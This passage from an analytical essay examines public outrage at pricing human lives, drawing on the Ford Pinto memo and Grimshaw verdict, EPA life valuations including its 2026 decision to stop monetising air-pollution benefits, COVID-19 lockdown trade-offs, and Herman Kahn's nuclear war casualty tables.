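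The stakes in the experiments also differed. Baron and Leshner's participants considered tiny risks to forests, dolphins or wild plants, and most had no personal stake in them. The settlers and Palestinians considered the certain loss of land or rights at the centre of a conflict they were living through, though the deals Ginges and colleagues offered them were hypothetical too, so nobody turned down real money. Many protected values in the survey lists therefore look like rules that people had not thought through, while the absolutists' values look like commitments. This is fairly good news for regulators, who mostly deal in small risks spread over many people, though publishing a price could still provoke outrage.

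### Five signs of a taboo reaction

These studies and the hospital experiment suggest five signs that anger at a calculation comes from a taboo on making it. Some of these signs will be hard to check in a public controversy, because nobody varies the offer at random.

1. People condemn the decision-maker even though he chose the life. In the hospital experiment this was mild disapproval, and it appeared when Robert hesitated.
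2. They condemn him more the longer he deliberated. This sign is useful only when he ends up saving the life, because Critcher and colleagues found the opposite when he let the child die.
3. They are indifferent to quantities, objecting as strongly to one expected death as to a hundred. Since people often neglect numbers when no taboo is involved, this sign means little without the others.
4. They get angrier when someone adds money to the offer. This is the most telling of the five, because a person who merely thinks the compensation too low should welcome more of it.
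5. Their anger eases when someone describes the choice as life against life. The new description must not add new facts, such as how many other patients the money will save, because those could change critics' minds by themselves.

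## Dollar values for lives at Ford and the US Environmental Protection Agency

Ford Motor Company and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have both put a price on a death in writing, and both have faced public anger over it. Ford used a very low price. The EPA drew protests in 2003 for using a lower price for people over 70 than for everyone else, and drew more in January 2026 when it stopped pricing deaths from two common air pollutants. A taboo on pricing lives could explain the anger at Ford, but it doesn't explain why people objected when the EPA stopped.

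### The sum in Ford's memo

In 1973, Ford staff wrote a memo about fires caused by fuel leaks in crashes. They estimated the costs and benefits of a design change to reduce leaks in rollovers. The magazine Mother Jones (1977) later published their figures.

| Item | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
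| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of changing cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The cost was almost three times the benefit, but that result depended on valuing each death at $200,000. If the other figures stay the same, the benefit equals the cost at about $689,000 per death.

*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) traces the $200,000 to the sums that courts typically award to a dead person's estate. It also matches a figure that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, published in 1972. The agency's total was $200,725, including $173,300 for lost productivity, $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering, and $900 for the funeral. Either way, the figure mostly measures what survivors and the economy lose.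 It leaves out what people would pay to avoid the risk, which the value of a statistical life measures.

Viscusi, an economist who has spent much of his career estimating that value, puts the gap at roughly a factor of ten. By 2013 the US Department of Transportation was using $9.1 million, about $1.7 million in 1973 dollars. At that value, preventing the 180 deaths alone would have been worth more than twice the cost of the change. Americans were poorer in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, but a figure well under half as large would still have reversed Ford's conclusion.

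### How the memo became the Pinto memo

In the popular version of the story, Ford knew that the fuel tank of its small Pinto would burst in rear-end collisions, calculated that the deaths would cost it less than an $11 repair to every car, and sold the car anyway. Much of this comes from *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 Mother Jones article in which Mark Dowie reported that Ford had rushed the Pinto into production despite bad crash tests. Dowie estimated that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people who would not otherwise have been seriously hurt.

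Gary Schwartz's *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) corrected several parts of the story. Ford prepared the memo for NHTSA to argue against a proposed safety standard on rollovers, not the rear-end crashes for which the Pinto was notorious. The 12.5 million vehicles included every vehicle the standard would have covered, not just Pintos, and the price per death was close to NHTSA's own. The memo was written about three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it can't have guided the design. Schwartz, a law professor, also thought the death toll was exaggerated. Federal investigators had counted 27 deaths by 1978.

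Schwartz did conclude that a reasonable person could fault Ford for leaving out improvements, costing about $9 a car, that would have made rear-end crashes more survivable. Years after his article, MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* still repeated the popular story that a cost-benefit analysis led Ford to reject an $11 alteration to each Pinto.

### What the jury punished

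In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto caught fire. Gray died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with disfiguring burns over his whole body.

The jury heard that Ford's tests had ruptured the tank at about 21 miles per hour, and that senior managers knew this. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), changes costing $15.30 a car would have kept the tank safe in a collision with a car of that size at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Jurors also saw an April 1971 report, exhibit 125, which recommended delaying protective tank liners from 1974 to 1976 to save $20.9 million. The liners would have cost $4 to $8 a car.

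In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, partly because the jury's figure was 44 times the compensation. The Court of Appeal upheld the reduction and rejected Ford's appeal. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, says the jurors chose $125 million to exceed the $124 million that Ford had earned on the Pinto. By another account, they were trying to match what they thought Ford had saved by delaying the repairs.

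Viscusi writes that the rollover memo was also used in court to show Ford's callousness. However, the Court of Appeal relied on the crash tests, exhibit 125 and the testimony of Harley Copp, a former Ford engineering executive, to explain why the jury could find malice. The court came close to condemning the arithmetic when it faulted Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits." But the trial judge had told the jurors that the law did not require Ford to build the safest possible car, so they could punish Ford without believing that safety should never be weighed against cost. The buyers also never agreed to the saving, because nobody had told them about the tank.

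Some commentators objected to the weighing itself. In 1978 the World Socialist Movement's *The Price of a Life* complained that Ford had weighed a human life against the price of a car and valued the life less. Ford also faced a criminal trial in Indiana over three deaths in another Pinto. According to the law professor Richard Epstein, feelings were so strong before the trial that Ford had it moved to another town. The jury acquitted the company in 1980.

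Schwartz saw a conflict between the law and public feeling. Under a negligence test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is required only if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. A company has to do a calculation like Ford's to know whether it has met the test, yet juries seem to punish companies for doing it. Defence lawyers told Schwartz they avoid any hint that money influenced a design.

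### Mock jurors and companies that did the sum

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, partly because GM had analysed the risks of fire and the cost of reducing them. GM engineer Edward Ivey had done one such calculation in 1973, multiplying 500 burn deaths a year by $200,000 each and dividing by 41 million GM cars, which comes to about $2.40 a car.

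The verdict prompted Viscusi (2000) to run an experiment, reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, with almost 500 adults eligible for jury service. Each read about a car accident and decided whether the company should pay punitive damages, and how much. Some read that the company had weighed the cost of a safer design against the lives it would save and rejected it. These participants were more likely to award punitive damages, and their awards were larger when the company had used a higher value for safety.

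The second result seems to undercut Viscusi's own advice, because a company that follows him and uses the government's figure for a life could pay more in damages than one that uses a court award. Viscusi's explanation is that jurors use the company's figure as an anchor, so someone who has just read a price of several million dollars is likely to write down a bigger number than someone who has read a smaller one. The result might also seem to suggest a taboo, since people with sacred values tend to get angrier when the offer rises, but anchoring could explain it without any difference in anger.

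The higher frequency of awards is harder to explain away, but it may arise because the analysis shows that the company knew about the danger. American courts award punitive damages largely for conscious disregard of a danger, and a company that has counted the expected deaths cannot say it didn't know about them. After a Georgia trial over a fire in a GM pickup, jurors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew." To isolate the effect of pricing lives, a researcher would compare two companies that know the same amount about the danger, only one of which puts a dollar value on the deaths.

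Other results suggest that jurors do make mistakes about risk. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi, 2000) reports that participants misapplied negligence rules, especially when a large loss was very unlikely, and that a sample of state judges did better. Real juries deliberate together, but this may not correct individual errors. According to Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, awards became larger and more variable after deliberation in the experiments in a 2002 book on punitive damages.

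### The discount for people over 70

In the early 2000s the EPA valued a statistical life at about $6.1 million, regardless of age. In 2002 and 2003, in analyses of President George W. Bush's Clear Skies plan and of pollution from diesel engines, the agency added an alternative estimate of $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people 70 or older. The 37% reduction came from a British survey in the 1980s, in which 70-year-olds were willing to pay less than 40-year-olds to reduce their risk of dying.

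Air pollution mostly kills old people, so the adjustment mattered. The benefit of a rule that prevented 100 deaths, 75 of them among people over 70, would fall from $370 million to $265 million.

Opponents called the adjustment the "senior death discount," and some joked that seniors were on sale at 37% off. Environmentalists and groups representing older people protested, and in May 2003 the EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would stop using the adjustment. That September the White House budget office issued Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis. Because the evidence is mixed, the circular tells agencies not to adjust the value of a statistical life for age. It also says that agencies valuing each year of life should use a higher figure for older people, who may have more savings to spend on their health.

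The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a serious case in 2004 that regulators should count years of life rather than lives, because a rule that saves a 20-year-old usually saves many more years than one that saves an 80-year-old. He denied that this discriminates against the old, since everyone who is old was once young and would have had the benefit then. His argument does not quite justify the EPA's discount, which assumed that older people value their own safety less. One British survey is thin evidence for that assumption.

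### No price for cleaner air

On January 12, 2026, the EPA published a final rule on new fossil-fuel turbines, which are mostly used to generate power. In the accompanying economic analysis, the agency said it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and PM2.5, fine particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that its past practice had given the public "false precision and confidence." The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported an internal email ordering similar language in all new clean-air rules.

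The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, objected that the agency would still consider lives saved when it set limits, and a spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not putting a dollar value on a health effect does not mean ignoring it. In the analysis, however, the agency promised only to keep quantifying emissions until it was confident enough in its models to price their effects. Counting tons of soot does not show how many lives a limit would save, and Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reports that the turbine rule came with no analysis of health benefits.

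The previous administration had relied heavily on these benefits. It estimated that its rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every $1 spent, according to Planet Detroit. The Trump administration complained that earlier analyses gave specific estimates without ranges or other qualifications. Scientists disagree about how many deaths very low levels of pollution cause, so the complaint is partly fair, but the obvious remedy is to publish the range. Leaving out the figure hides the uncertainty while still reporting the costs to industry in dollars.

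Great Lakes Now argues that decision-makers now have no clear way to compare a rule's costs with its health benefits. Environmental groups hinted at lawsuits. Jeff Holmstead, a senior EPA air official under Bush, saw little legal risk for the agency because neither the Clean Air Act nor the courts require it to put benefits in dollars, according to Bracewell (2026), the law firm where he works.

The effect probably depends on the kind of rule. The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards, so a missing dollar figure should matter less there. The agency must by law consider cost when it sets emission limits for new turbines, and a benefit with no dollar value is easier to overlook in that case.

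### Why all three caused anger

Critics of the EPA mostly wanted it to price lives. In 2003 they objected to a lower value for older people, and the protest died down once the discount was gone, although the agency went on valuing deaths at millions of dollars each. The reaction was similar in 2008, when the Associated Press reported that the EPA had cut its standard value by almost $1 million, to $6.9 million. In 2026 critics wanted the dollar values back. People who thought it wrong to price a life should have been relieved by the 2026 decision, and should have seen the 2003 discount as just a particularly ugly example of a practice they already opposed.

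Distrust explains the EPA cases better. Each time, the agency's choice made safety rules look less worthwhile, and critics already suspected the administration of wanting weaker rules. They took the figure as a sign of how much protection they would get. The 2003 case also raised an issue of equality, because the agency ranked some citizens below others in the same table.

The Ford case fits a taboo somewhat better, because some people objected to the comparison itself. But Ford also undervalued the deaths, knew about a danger that its customers did not, and kept the savings, at least as the jury saw it. Any of these could anger someone who has no objection to cost-benefit analysis. Schwartz pointed out, however, that part of the savings went to buyers through a lower price.

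Public reaction to the EPA is also poorly measured. Apparently nobody has run an experiment on either decision, and much of the protest came from organisations that wanted stricter rules and would have used whatever argument worked. The 2026 decision also doesn't show whether people prefer to leave lives unpriced when the protection stays the same, because the agency dropped the dollar values in a rule that weakened the limits.

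### Whether the anger is a mistake

Sunstein argues that much of the anger at companies like Ford is a mistake. In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), he proposes that people judge right and wrong with rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes give the wrong answer, such as the rule that you should not knowingly cause a death. He imagines two companies, each with ten million customers and each able to remove a danger for $100 million. Company A knows that its product will kill ten people. Company B knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death for each customer, which also comes to ten expected deaths. Sunstein predicts that people would punish Company A more, even though the two companies have done the same thing.

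If he is right, the anger could lead to more deaths by discouraging companies from analysing risks. Viscusi thinks this happened at GM. From the 1970s, juries punished carmakers for their risk analyses, and by the time GM's faulty ignition switches became a scandal in 2014, its staff were avoiding the word "defect." GM acknowledged 13 deaths, which at $9.1 million each come to $118 million, more than the $100 million a recall would have cost. A calculation using that value would have favoured the recall, even without the further deaths discovered later. Viscusi concedes that nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused GM's silence, and GM had other reasons to keep quiet about a defect.

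There is broader evidence that governments spend badly when they don't compare prices. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham studied 185 American life-saving measures that together cost about $21.4 billion a year and prevented about 56,700 early deaths. They estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective of these measures would prevent about 60,200 more. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, and the economist Frank Ackerman replied that many of the expensive pollution controls counted had never taken effect, so there was no spending on them to redirect. This objection weakens the estimate considerably, but it doesn't show that existing spending is well distributed.

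The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson disputed Sunstein's account of how people reason in a reply published alongside his article. She argued that people use moral rules of thumb flexibly, as starting points for deliberation, and that many apparent errors come from the settings in which researchers ask for judgements. A mock juror reading a short story alone, for example, cannot ask what the company told its customers. Sunstein's example of two companies is a good argument against judging by wording alone. Ford's case was different because its managers knew of failed crash tests and had cheap repairs available.

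The political scientist Steven Kelman objected to pricing lives at all. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981), he argued that an act, such as keeping a promise, can be right even when its costs exceed its benefits. He also thought that putting a price on something can lower its value, because saying it is not for sale is one way of cherishing it. The economist Robert Solow answered that cost-benefit analysis is needed only when society has to give up some of one good thing to get more of another. On this view, the dollars stand for things like schools, medicines or other people's safety, which society gives up whether or not anyone counts them.

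Solow's reply is strong, but it depends on the money saved going to something worthwhile. If the money goes to shareholders, the comparison is closer to the one the jury thought Ford had made.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Anderson herself objects to inferring the price of a life from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. She argues that a worker who takes such a job to support a family is acting responsibly toward that family and does not necessarily put a low value on being alive. People may also choose one thing as consumers but want another as citizens, after hearing one another's reasons, so a vote on workplace safety could reasonably set stricter standards than the labour market does.

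Sunstein replies that a rule can leave people worse off when they pay for their own protection. If they would pay at most $100 to remove a small risk, a rule that costs them $300 through higher prices or lower wages takes $200 they would rather have kept, and it hurts poor people most. He grants that the argument is weaker when someone else pays. This is often true of air pollution, because the people who breathe the soot are not always the ones who would pay to remove it.

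In *Priceless* (2004), Ackerman and Heinzerling make the more practical complaint that benefits that are hard to put in dollars tend to count for nothing, while companies supply detailed and often inflated estimates of costs. With a third author, they reexamined the celebrated decisions to take lead out of petrol, keep dams out of the Grand Canyon, and limit workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical that causes cancer. They concluded that the cost-benefit methods of the early 2000s would probably have rejected all three. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that lead is also one of its best successes. In 1985, an EPA analysis found that removing lead faster would bring benefits several times the cost, and it helped persuade the Reagan administration, which was hostile to regulation, to go ahead.

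Both sides can cite the EPA's 2026 decision as evidence. Sunstein's side can argue that it shows how easily officials leave lives out of a decision when those lives have no price. Ackerman and Heinzerling could answer that the omission matters only because the agency still adds up everything else in dollars. They would prefer officials to describe the deaths, illnesses and costs side by side and then make a judgement, without combining them into a single total. An agency that distrusted its dollar figures could do this by publishing a range of expected deaths next to the cost of the rule, but in its turbine analysis the EPA promised only to keep counting emissions.

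## Lives against lives during the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, American states closed businesses and told people to stay home to slow the spread of COVID-19, and millions of people lost their jobs. Supporters of the closures could accuse opponents of trading lives for money, a taboo trade-off. Opponents could reply that unemployment, isolation and delayed medical care also kill people, which would make the trade-off tragic, like the hospital director's choice between two boys who needed the same liver.

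### What officials said about lives and the economy

On March 23, 2020, Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, told Fox News that nobody had asked whether he, as a senior citizen, would risk his life to preserve the country for his children and grandchildren. "And if that's the exchange, I'm all in," he said. According to The Texas Tribune (2020), he was supporting President Trump's new focus on the economy despite fierce warnings from public health officials. He added that he wanted to "live smart" but did not want "the whole country to be sacrificed," according to a transcript by Rev.

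Patrick described a tragic trade-off between old people's safety and their grandchildren's future, without putting a price on a life, but his critics took it for a taboo one. Mediaite's *'Numbnuttery'* quoted a tweet by the comedy writer Mike Drucker, who summed up Patrick's message as letting hundreds of thousands of people die so that the country could have a lot of brands of cereal.

Lack of consent may also have caused some of the anger. Patrick volunteered himself and said he had spoken to "hundreds of people" who felt the same way, according to CBS News' *Texas lieutenant governor bashed for saying grandparents willing to die*, but older people who felt differently would have faced the extra risk too. The Texas Tribune's *Dan Patrick says "there are more important things than living"* (2020) reported that he kept making the argument in April.

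The day after Patrick's interview, Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, said "My mother is not expendable" and refused to "put a dollar figure on human life." According to a news report headlined *Cuomo: It's not the economy or public health, it's both*, he also denied that officials had to choose between the economy and public health, saying one strategy could serve both.

On May 5 he was more open about the choice. In New York State's *Rush Transcript* (2020), he said that nobody was asking aloud "how much is a human life worth?" and that both staying closed and reopening would do harm. He cited a forecast that the White House relied on, in which expected deaths by early August had risen from about 60,000 to 134,000, partly because states planned to reopen. Then he said that a human life is "priceless, period" and that New York's own plan "doesn't have a tradeoff."

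Cuomo's plan was to reopen gradually, watch infections, hospital admissions and deaths, and stop if they rose. Some people would still catch the virus before anyone noticed a rise, so the plan accepted some risk to life in return for reopening. Cuomo spoke openly about the trade-off other states were making but denied making one himself, much as Fiske and Tetlock would expect of an official. The Associated Press reported his remarks as a call for officials to be upfront about the human costs of reopening. This was a gentler reception than Patrick got, but a single news report is weak evidence of what the public thought.

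### A price on life that favoured staying home

While Cuomo refused to put a dollar figure on a life, economists did so to support the same policy. Greenstone and Nigam (2020), in *Does Social Distancing Matter?*, used an epidemic simulation to project that moderate distancing would save 1.7 million American lives by October 1, about 630,000 of them by keeping intensive care units from overflowing. They multiplied the deaths avoided in each age group by a value of a statistical life for that age, for a total of about $8 trillion, or $60,000 per household.

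Adjusting for age made a large difference to the estimated benefit. Bloomberg's *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful* (2020), a favourable column about the same research, had put the benefit at $17 trillion, or $10 million per life. The published total is equivalent to about $4.6 million per life. According to ProMarket, people over 70 received less than 40% of the benefit.

Greenstone and Nigam gave older people's lives a lower value, as the EPA had with its senior death discount. The epidemic mostly killed old people, yet the press seems to have been untroubled. Fortune (2020) presented the $8 trillion as an answer to people who feared that distancing would ruin the economy. The Becker Friedman Institute, Greenstone's institute at the University of Chicago, introduced the work with "Life is not priceless. But it's also not cheap."

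Thunström, Newbold and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*, estimating a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion after economic losses. The press again presented the price put on a life as a reason for caution. E&E News reported that distancing would save about 1.2 million lives, under the headline *If 1 life costs $10M, economists say keep the U.S. closed*.

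At $10 million each, those lives are worth $12 trillion, so the economic losses come to roughly $6.8 trillion. The net benefit would disappear if a life were worth less than about $5.7 million, and Greenstone and Nigam's average was below that. The two groups used different models, so their figures can be combined only tentatively. Still, someone could have used an age-adjusted price to argue for reopening, and would probably have met a much harsher reception.

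Pricing lives seems to have offended people less when the answer favoured protection, much as in the disputes over the EPA. But the evidence for 2020 is a few news stories. The reactions may also have differed because Patrick was a politician speaking on national television, while Greenstone and Nigam had written a working paper that most people never saw. A better test would show people the same calculation with the answer reversed.

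### Who gets blamed for the same harm

In a more controlled test of a related question, *Moralization of COVID-19 Health Response* (2021), Maja Graso, Fan Xuan Chen and Tania Reynolds asked whether fighting the virus had itself become a sacred value, in which case merely questioning the effort should cause outrage. They expected people to tolerate more harm from efforts to control the virus than from other policies.

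Their participants were 487 Americans and 180 New Zealanders, according to the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank that opposed lockdowns. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of each scenario, and participants gave most answers on 7-point scales.

| Scenario | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health expert whom people shame online (US) | He wanted fewer restrictions, or more | Participants accepted the shaming more when he wanted fewer |
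| Scientist who misjudges the epidemic (US) | He underestimated the danger, or overestimated it | Participants thought him more competent when he overestimated it |
| Police officer who abuses his authority (US) | He was enforcing COVID-19 rules, or speed limits | Participants punished him less when he was enforcing COVID-19 rules |
| Research proposal (New Zealand) | It asked whether trying to eliminate the virus would cause more suffering than not trying, or the reverse | Participants rated the proposal that questioned elimination lower |

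In the first scenario, a tweet told the expert, Dr. Bloom, that he should be "ashamed to call himself a health practitioner." Participants were more outraged, and found the tweet more civil, when he had challenged the restrictions. According to the University of Illinois' *Efforts to combat COVID-19 perceived as morally right*, people who worried more about the virus were more eager to punish or shame a scientist who argued against restrictions or accidentally underestimated the epidemic.

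This alone does not show a taboo, because in 2020 a reasonable person might have thought that Dr. Bloom's advice would kill more people than the opposite advice, and that underestimating an epidemic was more dangerous than overestimating it. The police scenario is a better test because the officer cited and detained the same number of people and prevented the same number of deaths in both versions. Even there, participants may have been more forgiving because they saw the pandemic as an emergency and speeding as a routine problem.

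The New Zealand experiment comes closest to testing whether people object to the question itself. Both proposals described the same methods and relied on the same evidence, but participants who read the one questioning elimination, the government's policy, thought its methods less rigorous and its information less accurate, according to the University of Otago (2020). They also trusted the researchers less, even to carry out their wishes for a donation.

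Participants may have been protecting a sacred value, or they may simply have doubted researchers who suspected harm from a policy that participants thought was successful. People often judge evidence more harshly when it points to a conclusion they find implausible, even on subjects that nobody holds sacred. The study could have helped separate these explanations by also testing a proposal that questioned a popular but morally neutral policy.

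The later paper *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* ties moral condemnation of health behaviour to the belief that it hurts other people, and reports no link with disgust. If that is right, people who condemned critics of the restrictions may have been reacting to a harm they expected, which is another reason for caution. Nobody appears to have directly replicated the experiments of Graso and her colleagues.

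### Deaths that are hard to see

Graso and her colleagues took no position on how governments should handle the virus, but they worried that people overlooked less visible suffering, such as lost livelihoods, late cancer diagnoses and "deaths of despair" from causes like substance abuse.

People who die of COVID-19 can be identified by name and date of death, and in 2020 newspapers updated the death count every day. A death from a missed cancer diagnosis may come years later and look like any other cancer death. If closing clinics raises the five-year risk of death among 50,000 patients from 2% to 2.2%, about 1,100 of them will die within five years instead of 1,000, but no doctor can say which 100 would otherwise have survived. Even counting the 100 requires an estimate of how many patients would have died if the clinics had stayed open.

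It is also hard to say what caused such deaths. Frightened customers would have avoided shops and hospitals even without a government order, so the virus accounts for some of the economic and medical damage. The people whom distancing saves are as anonymous as the cancer patients, because nobody can name a person who would have caught the virus and died. But officials could watch the COVID-19 count rise when they relaxed the rules, and they had no comparable count of any deaths caused by tightening them.

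People do weigh these other harms when someone names them. The University of Michigan's *Americans prioritized preventing lockdown harms over COVID-19 deaths* (2025) describes a study by the psychologist Terri Conley, who asked more than 1,000 Americans to imagine being in charge of public health. Given a choice between preventing COVID-19 deaths and another harm linked to lockdowns, 55% chose to prevent deaths from economic decline, 66% chose to prevent domestic violence, and 75% chose to prevent child abuse. When the choice was between COVID-19 deaths and all three harms together, 90% chose to prevent the three harms.

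These answers seem to conflict with the idea that Americans treated the fight against the virus as sacred, although Conley's participants chose between harms and did not have to judge anyone who questioned the restrictions. The percentages also do not show how many COVID-19 deaths people would have accepted to prevent one case of abuse.

### How well the taboo account fits

Two of the five signs of a taboo reaction cannot be checked here, because nobody varied how long an official deliberated or tested whether a larger economic benefit made people angrier. The first sign, condemning someone who weighs a life and then chooses to protect it, does not appear in the public record. Greenstone and Nigam weighed lives against money and favored protecting lives, and they seem to have received friendly coverage.

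Indifference to quantities is harder to judge. Sokolowska and Zaleskiewicz (2020), in *Willingness to Bear Economic Costs in the Fight Against the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked 354 Poles for the highest unemployment and inflation they would accept to reduce illness. Some read that half of 100 experts expected the measures to cut illness by 30% and half expected no effect. Others read that 10 experts expected the cut, 10 expected no effect, and 80 saw no basis for a forecast. The two groups accepted nearly the same unemployment rate, 9.9% and 10.2%. Participants' opinions about whether the lockdown worked made no difference either.

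Sokolowska and Zaleskiewicz conclude that people put health first and did not weigh it against the economy. But the experts who had an opinion were evenly split in both versions, so someone who did weigh the costs could easily have given the same answer twice. Participants also limited how much unemployment they would accept, which people who put health above everything else would have had no reason to do. The average limit was 11% for COVID-19, when the actual rate was 5%, and 9.2% for occupational diseases.

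The best evidence for a taboo comes from changing how the choice is described. Lesschaeve, Glaurdić and Mochtak (2021), in *Health versus Wealth during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 7,049 people in Bosnia-Herzegovina, Croatia and Serbia in April and May 2020. A large proportion rejected any increase in deaths, even to prevent a drastic rise in unemployment. People were more willing to accept deaths when the survey presented the choice as between the life chances of the young and the lives of the elderly, which was roughly Patrick's argument.

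The taboo account predicts this, but the new description also drew attention to how differently lockdowns affected the two generations. Some respondents may not have thought about this difference before, and the information could have changed their minds.

### Which side was sacred

Political differences raise a problem for the whole taboo account. In the American experiments by Graso and her colleagues, very conservative participants were less outraged than liberals by a scientist who argued against restrictions, but more outraged by one who challenged a state's decision to keep businesses open. If open businesses had meant only money to them, it is hard to see why the second scientist would have made them morally angry. They may have been defending people's livelihoods, their freedom, or the lives they expected closures to cost.

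Lesschaeve and colleagues treated civil liberties as a sacred value too. They expected people who doubted that the government would give up its emergency powers to see a tragic choice between health and freedom. Those people did accept more deaths, probably because they wanted the measures to end sooner. People with free-market views also accepted more deaths, which Lesschaeve and colleagues had predicted on the grounds that such people are used to pricing things.

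Attitudes also followed politics in a survey of 2,490 people in Italy, Britain and the United States. Filippin and Mantovani (2025), in *Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs*, had participants choose repeatedly between two outcomes, each with a given number of deaths and lost jobs. Most preferred fewer deaths, especially older or more left-wing participants. Having had COVID-19 or lost a loved one to it made no detectable difference.

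In the hospital story, the researchers could safely assume that nearly everyone would see the child's life as sacred and the hospital's budget as ordinary. In 2020, people disagreed about which things were sacred. A researcher who classes COVID-19 deaths as sacred and everything that closures damaged as ordinary has already accepted one side's view of the choice, and will find a taboo trade-off where the other side sees a tragic one.

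## Numbers for mass death in nuclear planning and physics experiments

In a 1960 book, the physicist Herman Kahn included a table that sorted nuclear wars by how many Americans they would kill, from 2 million to 160 million. Kahn was comparing deaths with other deaths, as many people later did in arguments over COVID-19. According to Tetlock, observers should accept such comparisons more easily than a price on life, but the book horrified many readers. Responses were mixed when physicists later estimated the odds that an experiment would destroy the planet, and when a judge priced human extinction at $600 trillion.

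### Kahn's postwar states

Kahn was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he argued against the common belief that a nuclear war would wipe out mankind. He wrote that "disasters come in very different sizes," as quoted in the Hoover Institution's summary of the book, and headed one table "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States."

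| Americans killed | Years for the economy to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

About 180 million people lived in the United States at the time, so in the last row nearly nine in ten die. Kahn complained that few people distinguished between 10 million dead and 100 million, because both seemed too horrible to think about. If shelters and evacuation could cut the toll from 100 million to 20 million, they would save 80 million people, but a government that refused to compare the two outcomes would have no reason to prepare them. Below the table he asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. He thought that most of them, and their descendants, could still lead normal and happy lives.

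The recovery times in Kahn's table were guesses. In 1979 a congressional research office studied attacks aimed mainly at military targets and reached a partly similar conclusion. According to Atomic Archive's extract from *The Effects of Nuclear War*, such an attack might kill as many as 20 million people and still have consequences that "might be endurable." But the office added that no government could predict the results with any confidence, which casts doubt on Kahn's recovery times.

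Other passages in Kahn's book come closer to a taboo trade-off. He proposed grading food by how much radioactive strontium it contained, keeping the cleanest for children and pregnant women and giving the worst edible grade to people over 40 or 50, most of whom would die of something else before they developed cancer. He also asked Americans how many American deaths they would accept to keep the country's promise to defend Europe. At first they usually said that no threat of retaliation would stop the United States. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, most named a figure between 10 million and 60 million. Baron and Leshner's students also gave up absolute answers when asked to look for exceptions, though Kahn's evidence came only from conversations that he was leading.

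### Newman's review and Kahn's reply

James Newman, a mathematician and an editor at Scientific American, reviewed the book in the magazine in 1961. He accused Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality" and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue*. Five years after the book appeared, The New York Review of Books reported that one critic had asked in outrage whether Kahn really existed.

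Kahn offered Scientific American an article in reply, but its editor, Dennis Flanagan, turned it down. Flanagan wrote that he saw little point in thinking about the unthinkable and would rather think about how to prevent nuclear war. He objected to doing the analysis at all, whatever it might conclude.

Kahn used the phrase as the title of his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He warned that nuclear war might seem immoral or insane "but it is not impossible," a line quoted in the Kirkus review of the book. He compared his critics to Victorians whose refusal to discuss forced prostitution had helped it continue. He asked those who disliked the icy rationality of analysts like him whether they would prefer "a warm, human error."

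This is a good answer to someone who objects only to the tone, but it doesn't address the fear that a government which expects to survive a war will be more willing to risk one. If shelters cut the death toll from 100 million to 20 million but make war more than five times as likely, they raise the expected number of deaths. Kahn believed that strategic threats could also prevent war. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) includes, as one kind of deterrence, using such threats to stop an enemy from highly provocative acts short of a direct attack. The threats are more believable if the country making them can survive retaliation. Neither side of the debate could measure how shelters would change the odds of war.

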